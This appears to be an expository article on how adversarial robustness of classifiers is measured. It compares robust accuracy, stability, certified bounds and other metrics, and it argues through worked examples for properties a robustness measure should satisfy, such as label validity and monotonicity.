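# What a measure of adversarial robustness should guarantee, and how common measures fall short

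## Robust accuracy and how it is measured

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps returning the correct label when someone deliberately makes small changes to the input. It matters most where someone gains by fooling the classifier. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give malware detection as an example. An attacker might slightly alter a malicious file so that it still does its damage but the detector labels it harmless. Most of the research, however, uses images, and most of the standard robustness figures come from tests on images.

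A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. Each image in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs in ten categories, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. These are whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. A neural network uses these numbers to compute a score for each category and predicts the category with the highest score.

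An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the first ones for image networks in 2013, and the changes were often too small for a person to notice. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a strong image network of the time, by shifting each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. They also attacked a simple model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by up to 0.25.

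### The size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. A norm is a rule that turns a whole list of changes, written δ, into a single size, and Carlini and Wagner describe the three norms in common use for images:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. It puts no limit on how many values change.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: square every change, add the squares, take the root.
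- The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that changed, however much each of them did.

The perturbation size, ε, limits how much an attacker may change an input. For CIFAR-10, the usual limit is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 8. A value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, and all 3,072 values in an image may change at once.

The norms can disagree about which of two changes is bigger. Moving every value by 8 steps has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or about 0.03, and an ℓ2 size of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. Moving one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 255 has a size of 1 under both norms. The second change is therefore about thirty times larger than the first by ℓ∞ but smaller by ℓ2. By ℓ0, the second change has the smallest possible size, one pixel, while the first has a size of 1,024 pixels. None of the three norms matches human perception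 exactly, as Carlini and Wagner concede, so a robustness figure means very little without its norm and ε.

### From distances to robust accuracy

Take an input x with correct label y. Its minimal adversarial distance, r(x), is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier answer something other than y:

r(x) = the minimum of ‖δ‖ over all δ for which f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ is still a valid image.

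Here f is the classifier and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen norm. If the classifier already gets x wrong, no change is needed, so r(x) = 0.

For the simplest classifiers, a formula gives r(x). A linear classifier with two labels multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant b, and picks its label by whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose an "image" has just two values, x = (0.6, 0.25), the weights are w = (3, −4), b = 0.6, and the correct label is the positive one. The score is 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.4. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit does best by moving both values by the full ε, which can lower the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The score reaches zero at ε = 1.4/7 = 0.2, so r(x) = 0.2. Under ℓ2, the best attack moves the input straight towards the boundary, and r(x) is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 1.4/√(9 + 16) = 0.28.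 Under ℓ0, r(x) = 1, because lowering the first value below 0.133 is enough to change the label. For ℓ∞ and ℓ2, r(x) is in general the score divided by a measure of the weights, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls a normalised margin.

The same sum explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. With 3,072 values instead of two, the attacker adds 3,072 small contributions that all move the sum in the same direction. With random noise of the same ℓ∞ size, about as many contributions raise the sum as lower it, so most of the noise cancels.

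Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs whose minimal adversarial distance is greater than ε:

RA(ε) = (number of test inputs with r(x) > ε) ÷ (number of test inputs).

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define robust accuracy as the share of inputs for which r(x) > ε. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main public leaderboard, define it as the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change. The two definitions agree because r(x) > ε means that no change of size ε or less produces a wrong answer. Both use the original label for every changed input, on the assumption that ε is too small for the correct label to change.

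Suppose a test set has five images with minimal adversarial ℓ∞ distances of 0, 3, 6, 11 and 20 steps out of 255. At ε = 8/255 two of them survive, so robust accuracy is 40%. At 15/255 it is 20%. At ε = 0 the only "change" available to the attacker is no change at all, four of the five images have r(x) > 0, and the result is 80%, the ordinary accuracy. This holds in general: r(x) is zero for the inputs that the classifier gets wrong and positive for those that it gets right, so RA(0) is accuracy on unaltered inputs, which researchers call clean accuracy. (An input lying exactly on the border between two labels would be an exception, but only a theoretical one.)

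Clean and robust accuracy can be very far apart on real networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with no special defence that has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Networks trained on adversarial examples do much better. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same perturbation size. It therefore misclassifies about 6% of the images without an attack, and an attacker can make it misclassify roughly another 18%.

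### Stability and astuteness

Robust accuracy requires the answer to be correct and to stay the same under small perturbations of the input. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, separate these two requirements. They measure the distance from an input x to the nearest input that gets a different answer from x, whether or not the answer at x is correct. They define robustness as the share of inputs for which this distance is at least ε, though stability is a less confusing name for it. Astuteness is the share of inputs for which the distance is at least ε and the answer is also correct. It is the same as robust accuracy, apart from the trivial difference between "at least" and "more than".

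If the classifier labels the first of the five images a dog when it shows a cat, and it takes a change of 12 steps to get any other answer, that image is stable at 8/255 but wrong. Stability at 8/255 is therefore 60%, while astuteness is still 40%.

The extreme case is a constant classifier, which gives every input the same label, such as "cat". No change to an input alters its answer, so its stability is 100% at every ε and under every norm. Its astuteness on the CIFAR-10 test set is 10%, because each of the ten categories has the same number of images. Wang and colleagues also point out that *only* a constant classifier can be stable around every possible input. Any classifier that uses at least two labels has a border between them, and a tiny change to an input next to that border can change its label. This is why they evaluate stability on inputs drawn from the data rather than on all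 possible inputs.

Astuteness cannot be calculated from accuracy and stability reported separately. A classifier with 90% accuracy and 70% stability could have an astuteness of 70%, if every stable answer is correct, or 60%, if every wrong answer is stable. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) uses "adversarial accuracy" for the share of inputs on which the answer does not change, which is stability, so a constant classifier gets a perfect score. Because the names can mislead, it is worth checking the formulas before comparing two papers' figures.

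### Why the exact value is usually out of reach

The claim that r(x) > ε covers every allowed change. At 8/255 each CIFAR-10 value can take up to 17 settings, so one photograph has something like 17^3072 altered versions, a number with nearly 3,800 digits and far too many to try. The linear formula above covers infinitely many changes with one division, but a typical neural network is harder to check because it is made of many linear pieces. Its basic unit, the ReLU, passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero, and each unit that could do either doubles the number of cases to consider. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025)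 proves that, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, enumerating the cases is essentially the best possible method for some closely related questions about ReLU networks.

These are worst-case results, and a small network can be easier to evaluate than the worst case. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, computed exact robust accuracy for a few classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, another standard collection. One of them had 4,804 ReLU units. For a typical image and ε = 0.1, their method showed that all but about 121 of these units never switched between on and off within the allowed changes, so a solver could finish the remaining problem in a few seconds. The whole test set took about ten hours.

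For larger networks, researchers settle for upper and lower bounds. An attack searches for a harmful change, typically by taking small steps along the gradient (the direction in which the network's error grows fastest) while staying within ε. If it finds a harmful change of size d, then r(x) is at most d, and perhaps less, because a better search might have found a smaller one. If it finds none within ε, the input counts as a survivor, even though a harmful change may exist. The share of survivors is the measured robust accuracy, which is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. The leaderboard's 75.28% is such a bound, obtained with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run in sequence, each on the inputs that the earlier ones failed to break.

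A robustness proof shows that no change within ε alters the network's correct answer, usually by calculating a range wide enough to contain every score the network could produce under such changes. If the correct label scores highest even for the worst combination of scores in that range, the input is safe. Otherwise, the input may still be safe, because the range also contains scores that no real change can produce. The share of inputs with a successful proof is the certified accuracy, which is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

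All three numbers are available for the digit classifier of Tjeng and colleagues. An earlier proof method certified 94.18% of the test images, the true robust accuracy was 95.62%, and accuracy under a standard attack was 95.89%. These bounds are close largely because the network was trained to make proofs easy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at 8/255. The one trained with proofs in mind has a certified accuracy of 35.84% and a measured robust accuracy of 36.69%. The other, trained only against attacks, has a measured robust accuracy of 41.99%, but the paper puts its certified accuracy at roughly zero because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. The second network may well be more robust, but its true robust accuracy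 could lie anywhere between roughly 0 and 42%, so the bounds do not settle which of the two is better.

RobustBench reports only attack results, on the grounds that proofs tend to badly understate the robustness of networks that were not trained with such proofs in mind. However, attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The bound is loose if the attack is weak, and attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to robustness.

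### Other measures in use

Robust accuracy at one ε has several alternatives, some of them closely related. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), for example, also reports an attack success rate, which excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack. For the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model, this would be (93.6 − 75.28) ÷ 93.6, or about 20%. Other measures don't use a fixed ε, or don't focus on the worst case. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) lists measures of how many of the changes within ε cause an error, whereas robust accuracy depends only on whether any does.

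| Measure | What it reports |
|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at one ε | Share of inputs that keep the correct label under every change of size ε or less |
| Attack success rate | Share of correctly labelled inputs for which a given attack finds a harmful change |
| Mean minimal distance | Average of r(x) over the test inputs |
| Average certified radius | Average size of change up to which a proof guarantees the correct answer, with zero for wrong answers |
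| Random-perturbation accuracy | Share of correct answers when the changes are random draws and not an attacker's choice |
| Model-statistic proxies | A quantity computed from the model itself, such as how steeply its scores change with the input |

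## The properties to require of a robustness measure

The measures in the table above can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders, so anyone choosing a measure has to decide what a robustness score must get right. To state the requirements, let S(x) be the set of versions of a test input x that an attacker may produce. This set always includes x and is usually every valid image within ε of x. Let c(x) be the true label of x according to the task's own standard, such as a panel of people. Let M(f, S) be the score of a classifier f, where a higher score means a more robust classifier.

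### Which label the changed answer has to match

Suppose an attacker changes an input x into x′, and the classifier answers f(x′). Whether this answer counts as an error depends on what it is compared with, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) finds three choices in the literature. Comparing it with f(x), the classifier's answer before the change, gives stability. Comparing it with c(x), the label of the original input, gives robust accuracy. The third choice is c(x′), the true label of the changed input.

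Label validity is the requirement that a measure use c(x′):

x′ counts as an error if and only if f(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Without it, a score can penalise right answers and reward wrong ones. In a made-up task, the inputs are shades from 0 to 10. The true label is "dark" below 4, "medium" from 4 to 6 and "light" above 6. The test set has two shades, 3 (dark) and 7 (light), and the attacker may move a shade by up to 1.5. One classifier always gives the true label. A second labels shades below 5 "dark" and shades above 5 "light". A third labels every shade "dark". Each figure below is the share of test inputs for which every allowed change passes the comparison.

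| Changed answer compared with | True labeller | Single border at 5 | Always "dark" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own earlier answer, f(x) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| The original label, c(x) | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| The true label now, c(x′) | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The true labeller gets 0% robust accuracy because it correctly calls the shade 4.5 "medium". If the attacker can only move a shade by 0.5, no true label changes, and the last two rows are both 100%, 100% and 50%. Robust accuracy therefore has label validity only at sizes where c(x′) = c(x) for every allowed change to every test input.

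This can hold around the test inputs but not around every possible input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) points out that if it held around every input, all inputs would have the same true label. Similarly, only a constant classifier can be stable everywhere.

Attainability is the requirement that a perfect classifier get a perfect score:

M(c, S) = the highest possible score.

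Attainability follows from label validity. If f = c, then f(x′) = c(x′) for every x′, so there are no errors to count. The converse doesn't hold, because a useless measure that gives every classifier 100% also satisfies attainability.

When attainability fails, improving the score can make a model worse. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) show this in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, using label probabilities to allow for inputs whose label is uncertain. The usual robust error compares the model's probabilities at x′ with the true probabilities at x. Even a model that reproduces the true probabilities everywhere therefore has a positive error, equal to the amount by which those probabilities vary within S(x). In a toy problem with one input value and two labels, that amount was about 0.12. Once training pushed the error below 0.12, the model began to move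 away from the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues propose comparing both sets of probabilities at x′, so that a model that matches the true probabilities has zero error.

This defect may explain some of the reported conflict between accuracy and robustness, but probably not all of it. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) constructs a task in which any classifier with at least 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This includes the Bayes-optimal classifier, the most accurate one that the data allow. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) adds a reference labeller to the definition, assumes that the reference is Bayes optimal, and proves that the trade-off disappears. Whether the low score is a fault in the measure therefore depends on how the correct label of a changed input is defined. It is a fault if the correct label is the Bayes-optimal classifier's output,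 but if the correct label is the one a person would give, and a person would still give the old label, then the classifier is fragile.

Label validity is harder to ensure when labels are uncertain. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* tested this on Moons, an artificial set of points in two overlapping crescents. The classifier had a certified accuracy of 84.24% by the usual definition, but the share of points with *every* sampled neighbour correctly labelled was below 10⁻⁷, because nearly every point had some neighbour from the other crescent. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 2/255, the drop was only from 60.12% to 54.26%. A strict right-or-wrong count therefore needs a task in which each input has one true label. For other tasks, a comparison of probabilities like Pang and colleagues' is better.

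The next requirement concerns constant classifiers. Let f_k be the classifier that answers k to everything. If the test set contains at least two labels, then

M(f_k, S) < the highest possible score.

Worst-case measures with label validity satisfy this automatically, because S(x) includes x itself and f_k is wrong on any unaltered x whose label is not k. Robust accuracy satisfies it at every ε for the same reason. Stability does not, so a user who ranks models by stability alone could choose one that ignores its input.

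### More allowed changes, and the direction of error

A score should never improve because the attacker has more options. In symbols, monotonicity means that

if S₁(x) ⊆ S₂(x) for every x, then M(f, S₂) ≤ M(f, S₁).

Any measure that requires success on *every* allowed change has this property. A classifier that succeeds on all of S₂(x) also succeeds on all of S₁(x), because S₁(x) is part of S₂(x). Enlarging the set therefore cannot increase the share of inputs that survive. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) notes the special case that robust error is never below ordinary error. Averages over random changes can violate monotonicity. If the extra changes are mostly harmless, a tester could raise a model's score by enlarging the set, which nominally makes the test harder.

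Monotonicity also helps with estimation. Since the exact value of M is usually out of reach, a user needs to know which way the estimate M̂ can be wrong:

either M̂ ≥ M in every case, or M̂ ≤ M in every case.

An attack tries only a subset T(x) of S(x), so M(f, T) ≥ M(f, S) by monotonicity. The robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

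Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on a model's true robust accuracy, but the difference between two models' measured accuracies is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference. If two models have measured robust accuracies of 60% and 55%, the true gap may be larger or smaller than 5 points. Mu and Lim warn that a ranking by attack results may differ from the true ranking for this reason. The order is certain only when one model's certified accuracy exceeds the other's measured robust accuracy.

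Tibo, Jaeger and Larsen (2020), in *A general framework for defining and optimizing robustness*, also require that the definition of robustness not depend on the tool that measures it. On this view, the success rate of a particular attack estimates robustness but can't define it. This rule is useful in practice because, if the attack were part of the definition, a defence that merely confused that attack would by definition make the model more robust.

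### Agreement with the whole curve

Order agreement applies when one model is at least as good as another at every perturbation size. With RA_f(ε) for the robust accuracy of f,

if RA_f(ε) ≥ RA_g(ε) for every ε ≥ 0, then M(f) ≥ M(g).

If one model is more accurate than another at every perturbation size, a robustness measure should not rank it as less robust. Attack success rate, the share of correctly classified images on which an attack succeeds, can violate this requirement. Suppose model A has 90% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy, model B has 60% and 50%, and A is also more accurate at every other perturbation size. Out of every 100 images, attacks succeed on 30 of the 90 that A classifies correctly (33%) and on 10 of the 60 that B classifies correctly (17%), so B looks about twice as robust as A.

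Dividing by clean accuracy causes the reversal, but some authors favor it. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) objects that the area under the robustness curve depends on clean accuracy, which makes comparisons unfair between models that start from different levels. *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) rescales each curve to start at 1 before taking the area. The rescaled area measures how quickly a model loses its initial accuracy, which is reasonable to study. It's a poor basis for choosing a model to deploy, because a user suffers from every wrong answer, including those that needed no attack.

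Mean minimal distance does respect order agreement. For a single input, r(x) is the length of the interval of sizes that the input survives, so

r(x) = ∫₀^∞ 1[r(x) > ε] dε,

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Averaging both sides over the test set turns the bracket into the share of inputs with r(x) > ε, which is robust accuracy:

mean of r(x) = ∫₀^∞ RA(ε) dε.

The mean distance is the area under the robustness curve, so if one curve is never below another, its area is at least as large. Tibo and colleagues use the same identity for distances to the nearest change of answer. The five images from earlier, with distances of 0, 3, 6, 11 and 20 steps, have a mean of 8. Their robust accuracy is 80% up to 3 steps, 60% from there to 6, 40% to 11 and 20% to 20, so the area is 2.4 + 1.8 + 2.0 + 1.8 = 8.

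The same identity shows a problem with constant classifiers. A constant classifier gets 10% of CIFAR-10 images right, and no change to those images makes it wrong, so r(x) is infinite for them and so is the mean. If each distance is capped at 255 steps, the largest possible ℓ∞ change, the constant classifier still has a mean of 25.5, more than three times the 8 above. With a cap of 8 steps, its mean is 0.8 and the five-image classifier's is 5.

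Order agreement does not rank two models whose curves cross. It can also conflict with the true label. In the shades example, the classifier with a single border at 5 has r(x) = 2 for both test inputs, while the true labeller has r(x) = 1. The single-border classifier is at least as robust at every size, so order agreement requires M(single border) ≥ M(true labeller). Attainability gives the true labeller the highest possible score. A measure with both properties must therefore give both classifiers that score, even though the single-border classifier is wrong about every medium shade.

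Reasonable requirements conflict in other settings too. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (2020) studies scores for how safely a system meets several requirements at once, such as reaching a target and avoiding an obstacle. It proves that no rule for combining the separate scores can be smooth, always have the right sign, and return the common value when all the scores are equal. A measure for classifiers can avoid the conflict by comparing curves only up to a size at which no true label changes, or by shaping the allowed sets so that those of differently labelled examples never overlap.

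### A scale with fixed ends

A score is easier to compare across models if it stays between fixed limits, 0 ≤ M(f, S) ≤ 1. *Evaluating the Evaluators* points out that some papers report success rates for changes of a fixed size while others report the median size of a successful change, and there is no way to convert one into the other. The limits must also correspond to cases that a user can recognise. Any distance r can be converted to a number between 0 and 1 with r/(1 + r), but a user wouldn't know what a score of 0.6 meant.

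Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, turn this into explicit conditions. Their models don't output labels. They convert an image into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to have length 1, which other programs then use for tasks such as classification. The changes are ordinary edits such as JPEG compression, brightness adjustment and blurring. Each edit has a setting k from a set K, and K includes "no change". Their score R runs in the opposite direction to M, with 0 for the most robust model. They require five properties:

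- **Bounded range:** 0 ≤ R ≤ 1.
- **Monotonicity:** if K₁ ⊆ K₂, then R(K₁) ≤ R(K₂). The paper prints "<", but its proof establishes "≤", and "<" is impossible when the two sets are equal.
- **Best case:** R = 0 if every edited version has the same embedding as the original.
- **Worst case:** R = 1 if the embeddings for some of the settings in K add up to the zero vector, as they do when they point evenly in all directions.
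- **Rotation invariance:** R stays the same if one rotation turns all the embeddings together.

They test three measures. The cosine measure is (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the largest angle between the embeddings of any two edited versions. The Euclidean measure is half the largest distance between any two embeddings. DivergenceRadius is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the embeddings.

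The measures differ on three embeddings at 120° to one another in a plane. The embeddings add up to zero, so R should be 1. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so the cosine measure gives (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. The Euclidean measure gives 0.87, the square root of 0.75. This relation holds for any two vectors u and v of length 1, because ‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2cos(u, v), so half the distance is √((1 − cos(u, v))/2). Any other strictly increasing function that keeps 0 at 0 and 1 at 1 would also map 0.75 to a value below 1. The shortfall grows with the number of directions. Five embeddings spread as evenly as possible have a cosine of −0.25 between any two, and the cosine measure drops to 0.625.

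DivergenceRadius is exactly 1 when the embeddings sum to zero. Suppose n such embeddings uᵢ lie in a ball with centre a and radius r. Each satisfies ‖uᵢ − a‖² = 1 − 2uᵢ·a + ‖a‖² ≤ r². Averaging the n inequalities removes the middle term and leaves 1 + ‖a‖² ≤ r², so r is at least 1. The ball of radius 1 around the origin contains every embedding, so the smallest possible r is 1. Monotonicity holds because a ball that contains all the embeddings for K₂ also contains those for K₁. DivergenceRadius meets all five conditions, and the remaining ones are easy to check.

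The failure of the cosine measure made little difference on real images. Liu and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINO v2 families, and both measures led to the same general findings. The worst-case condition is a good test of whether the top of the scale is meaningful, but the worst case never occurred in these tests, and the models were all near the bottom of the scale. Under JPEG compression, for example, the average radius was 0.084 for one CLIP model and 0.038 for a DINO v2 model of the same design. The finding that classification accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew is more useful in practice. A line fitted on half of the data predicted accuracy on the other half with little error.

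For classifiers, the counterpart of rotation invariance is that a measure should not change when none of the classifier's answers change. Multiplying all of a network's category scores by ten makes the scores ten times steeper without changing any answer. A proxy based on raw steepness would nevertheless rate the network as more fragile.

### Whether a model that never changes its answer is robust

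A model that turns every image into the same embedding would be useless, but it would get a perfect score under Liu and colleagues' best-case condition. They encountered this problem when they tried to improve robustness by fine-tuning a CLIP model to keep the embeddings of edited images close to those of the originals. A second training term kept the new embeddings close to those from before fine-tuning. With both terms, the embeddings became more stable and accuracy barely changed. Without the second term, the model became more stable but less useful.

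Tibo and colleagues accept this consequence in their first postulate, which states that robustness and accuracy are separate properties, so a constant classifier must always be maximally robust. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) also counts constant classifiers as robust, but warns that a robust classifier is not necessarily a good one. By contrast, *A Learning and Masking Approach to Secure Learning* (2017) deliberately ties its definition to accuracy, and *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* rejects defining robustness by consistency alone because a constant classifier has low accuracy.

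The case for a separate stability score is that it can be combined with accuracy later. Tibo and colleagues prove that if a classifier has accuracy α, and a change alters the true label on a share λ of inputs and the classifier's answer on a share δ, then accuracy on the changed inputs is at least α − λ − δ. With 90% accuracy, λ = 1% and δ = 5%, at least 84% of the answers on the changed inputs are correct. Combining the scores also keeps a constant classifier's perfect stability from misleading readers, because with ten equally common labels and λ = 0, the bound is only 10%.

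Stability isn't always an advantage, however. With two labels, an answer is correct after a change if it was right and stayed the same or was wrong and flipped. If being right and staying the same are independent, accuracy after the change is

A·s + (1 − A)(1 − s),

where A is accuracy before the change and s is stability. Nana Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, derives this relation for unbiased classifiers and points out that greater stability *lowers* the result when A is below one half. At A = 40%, raising s from 70% to 90% reduces accuracy after the change from 46% to 42%.

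Which view is reasonable depends mostly on whether the task has labels yet. The maker of an embedding model doesn't know what its users will classify, so stability is almost all they can measure. Measuring stability also helps with diagnosis, because it separates errors that a change caused from errors that were already there. For choosing a classifier, ranking models or training towards a target, a score based on accuracy is much safer, since people will optimise whatever single number they see. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), which discusses robustness standards under the EU's AI Act, takes a middle position. It requires the system's *performance*, meaning how well it does its intended task, to stay stable. The assessment starts only after the system has performed adequately under normal conditions, which rules out the constant classifier before its stability is measured.

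### Where other lists agree

Apart from the dispute about accuracy, the published lists overlap a fair amount. Liu and colleagues fix both ends of the scale. *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (2024) similarly tests measures for methods that explain a model's answers, requiring a score of 1 on explanations known to be perfect and 0 on random ones. Like Tibo and colleagues, *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* calls for independence from the measuring tool, in its case a metric that is valid for any attack. Several theoretical papers besides Pang and colleagues' call for attainability in some form. For example, *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) chooses the region around each input so that some classifier can have the best possible accuracy and keep all of it under attack. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*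 (2021) argues that the required robustness should vary with the margins between classes in the data.

Other requirements turn up only once or twice. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) calls for a score that depends little on the choice of test samples. *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models* (2026) requires a metric to work for discrete, continuous and mixed inputs. Both requirements are sensible, but they concern how reliable and widely applicable a measure is more than what it should count as robust.

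A list of properties can sometimes determine the measure completely. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proves that its axioms for the stability of explanations leave only one family of scores, and that dropping any axiom allows pathological ones. The requirements for classifiers are weaker. Robust accuracy at any ε too small to change a true label meets all of them, and so does the average of robust accuracy over all perturbation sizes up to that ε. These scores can rank two models differently. This fits Huang's view in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (2026) that each such number is only one projection of a richer structure.

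## Deciding the correct label of a perturbed input

Label validity depends on c(x′), the true label of the perturbed input, but a test set contains only c(x), the label of the original. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, names the three rules for judging a changed answer. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, by Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), studies two of them under other names. Under each rule, an input x fails if at least one x′ within ε of it meets the condition in the table, and the score is the share of inputs that don't fail.

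| Rule | Condition for failure | Name in Diochnos and colleagues | Name in Gourdeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original label | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | Corrupted instance | Constant in the ball |
| True label | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | Error region | Exact in the ball |
| Prediction change | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | Prediction change | (none) |

The "ball" is the set of all inputs within distance ε of x. A classifier passes the constant-in-the-ball test if it gives every input in the ball the original label of x, and the exact-in-the-ball test if it gives each of those inputs its own true label. The "error region" is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and an attacker succeeds by moving x into it.

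Robust accuracy uses the original-label rule. Gourdeau's thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), calls it the most widely used definition, and Salvatore and colleagues still use it in 2026.

The original-label and true-label rules agree when no change within ε alters the true label. If the classifier is also right about every unaltered input, so that f(x) = c(x), the prediction-change rule agrees with them too. Diochnos and colleagues accept that both conditions can hold for images that look alike to people, but not in general.

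### One threshold under three rules

Suppose that inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, that the true label is positive above 0 and negative below, and that ε = 0.2. The range has length 2, so an interval of length 0.4 within it contains 20% of the inputs. A classifier with threshold t labels inputs above t as positive and inputs below t as negative.

Under the original-label rule, a positive input fails if the attacker can push it below t, which means that x < t + 0.2. A negative input fails if the attacker can push it above t, which means that x > t − 0.2. For any t between −0.2 and 0.2, the failing positives run from 0 to t + 0.2 and the failing negatives from t − 0.2 to 0. Their combined length is

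(t + 0.2) + (0.2 − t) = 0.4.

The threshold t cancels out, so every classifier in this range scores 80%. Moving t to the right exposes more positive inputs but protects the same number of negative ones. The perfect classifier (t = 0) therefore gets the same score as one with t = 0.2, which mislabels 10% of the unaltered inputs.

Under the prediction-change rule, an input fails if it lies within 0.2 of t. This interval has length 0.4 for every t from −0.8 to 0.8, so the score is again 80%, even at t = 0.8, where clean accuracy is only 60%.

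Under the true-label rule, the perfect classifier has no error region and scores 100%. A classifier with t = 0.1 is wrong between 0 and 0.1. The attacker can move any input between −0.2 and 0.3 into that region. This range has length 0.5, so 25% of the inputs fail.

A classifier that always answers "positive" never changes its answer, so it scores 100% under the prediction-change rule. Under the original-label rule, it fails on the negative half of the inputs. Under the true-label rule, it also fails on the positive inputs below 0.2, because the attacker can turn them into negative ones. In total, it then fails on an interval of length 1.2, which is 60% of the inputs.

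| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Original label | True label | Prediction change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0 (perfect) | 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Threshold 0.1 | 95% | 80% | 75% | 80% |
| Always "positive" | 50% | 50% | 40% | 100% |

The original-label rule understates the perfect classifier's robustness by 20 points and overstates the robustness of the classifier with threshold 0.1 by 5 points. Both errors come from inputs that cross zero. If an attacker moves −0.1 to 0.05, the true label becomes positive. The perfect classifier correctly outputs "positive", but the original-label rule counts this as an error. The classifier with threshold 0.1 still outputs "negative", which is now wrong but counts as correct under the rule. Keeping the same output after the true label has changed is called excessive invariance.

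The original-label rule gives the same score to all thresholds between −ε and ε, so a smaller ε reduces the problem. At ε = 0.05, the perfect classifier scores 95% and the one with threshold 0.1 scores 92.5%. A larger ε makes the problem worse. The perfect classifier scores 1 − ε, so the constant classifier scores higher once ε exceeds 0.5.

### Bigger distortions with yes-or-no inputs

The distortion can be much larger than in the threshold example. Gourdeau and colleagues consider parity, where the input is a list of bits and the label indicates whether a chosen set of them contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in the set changes the true label. A perfect parity classifier therefore scores 0% under the original-label rule if the attacker can flip even one bit, but 100% under the true-label rule.

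Diochnos and colleagues found a large error in the other direction. Their inputs are lists of 100 random bits, and the true label is "yes" only if every bit in some target set is 1. The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts with the rule "yes only if all 100 bits are 1" and drops a bit from the rule whenever that bit is 0 in a "yes" example. With 20 bits in the target set, about one input in a million is a "yes". The 7,232 training examples almost always contain none, so the algorithm keeps its starting rule.

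The researchers then measured the average number of bits that an attacker must flip. Under the original-label and prediction-change rules, the average is about 50, because roughly half of the 100 bits are 0 and the attacker must change them all to 1 before the learned rule outputs "yes". Under the true-label rule, the average is only about 10, because flipping the ten or so zeros in the target set makes the true label "yes" while the learned rule still outputs "no". The original-label rule therefore overstates the average distance about fivefold. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, since the learned rule is wrong on only about one random input in a million.

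### What the true-label rule requires

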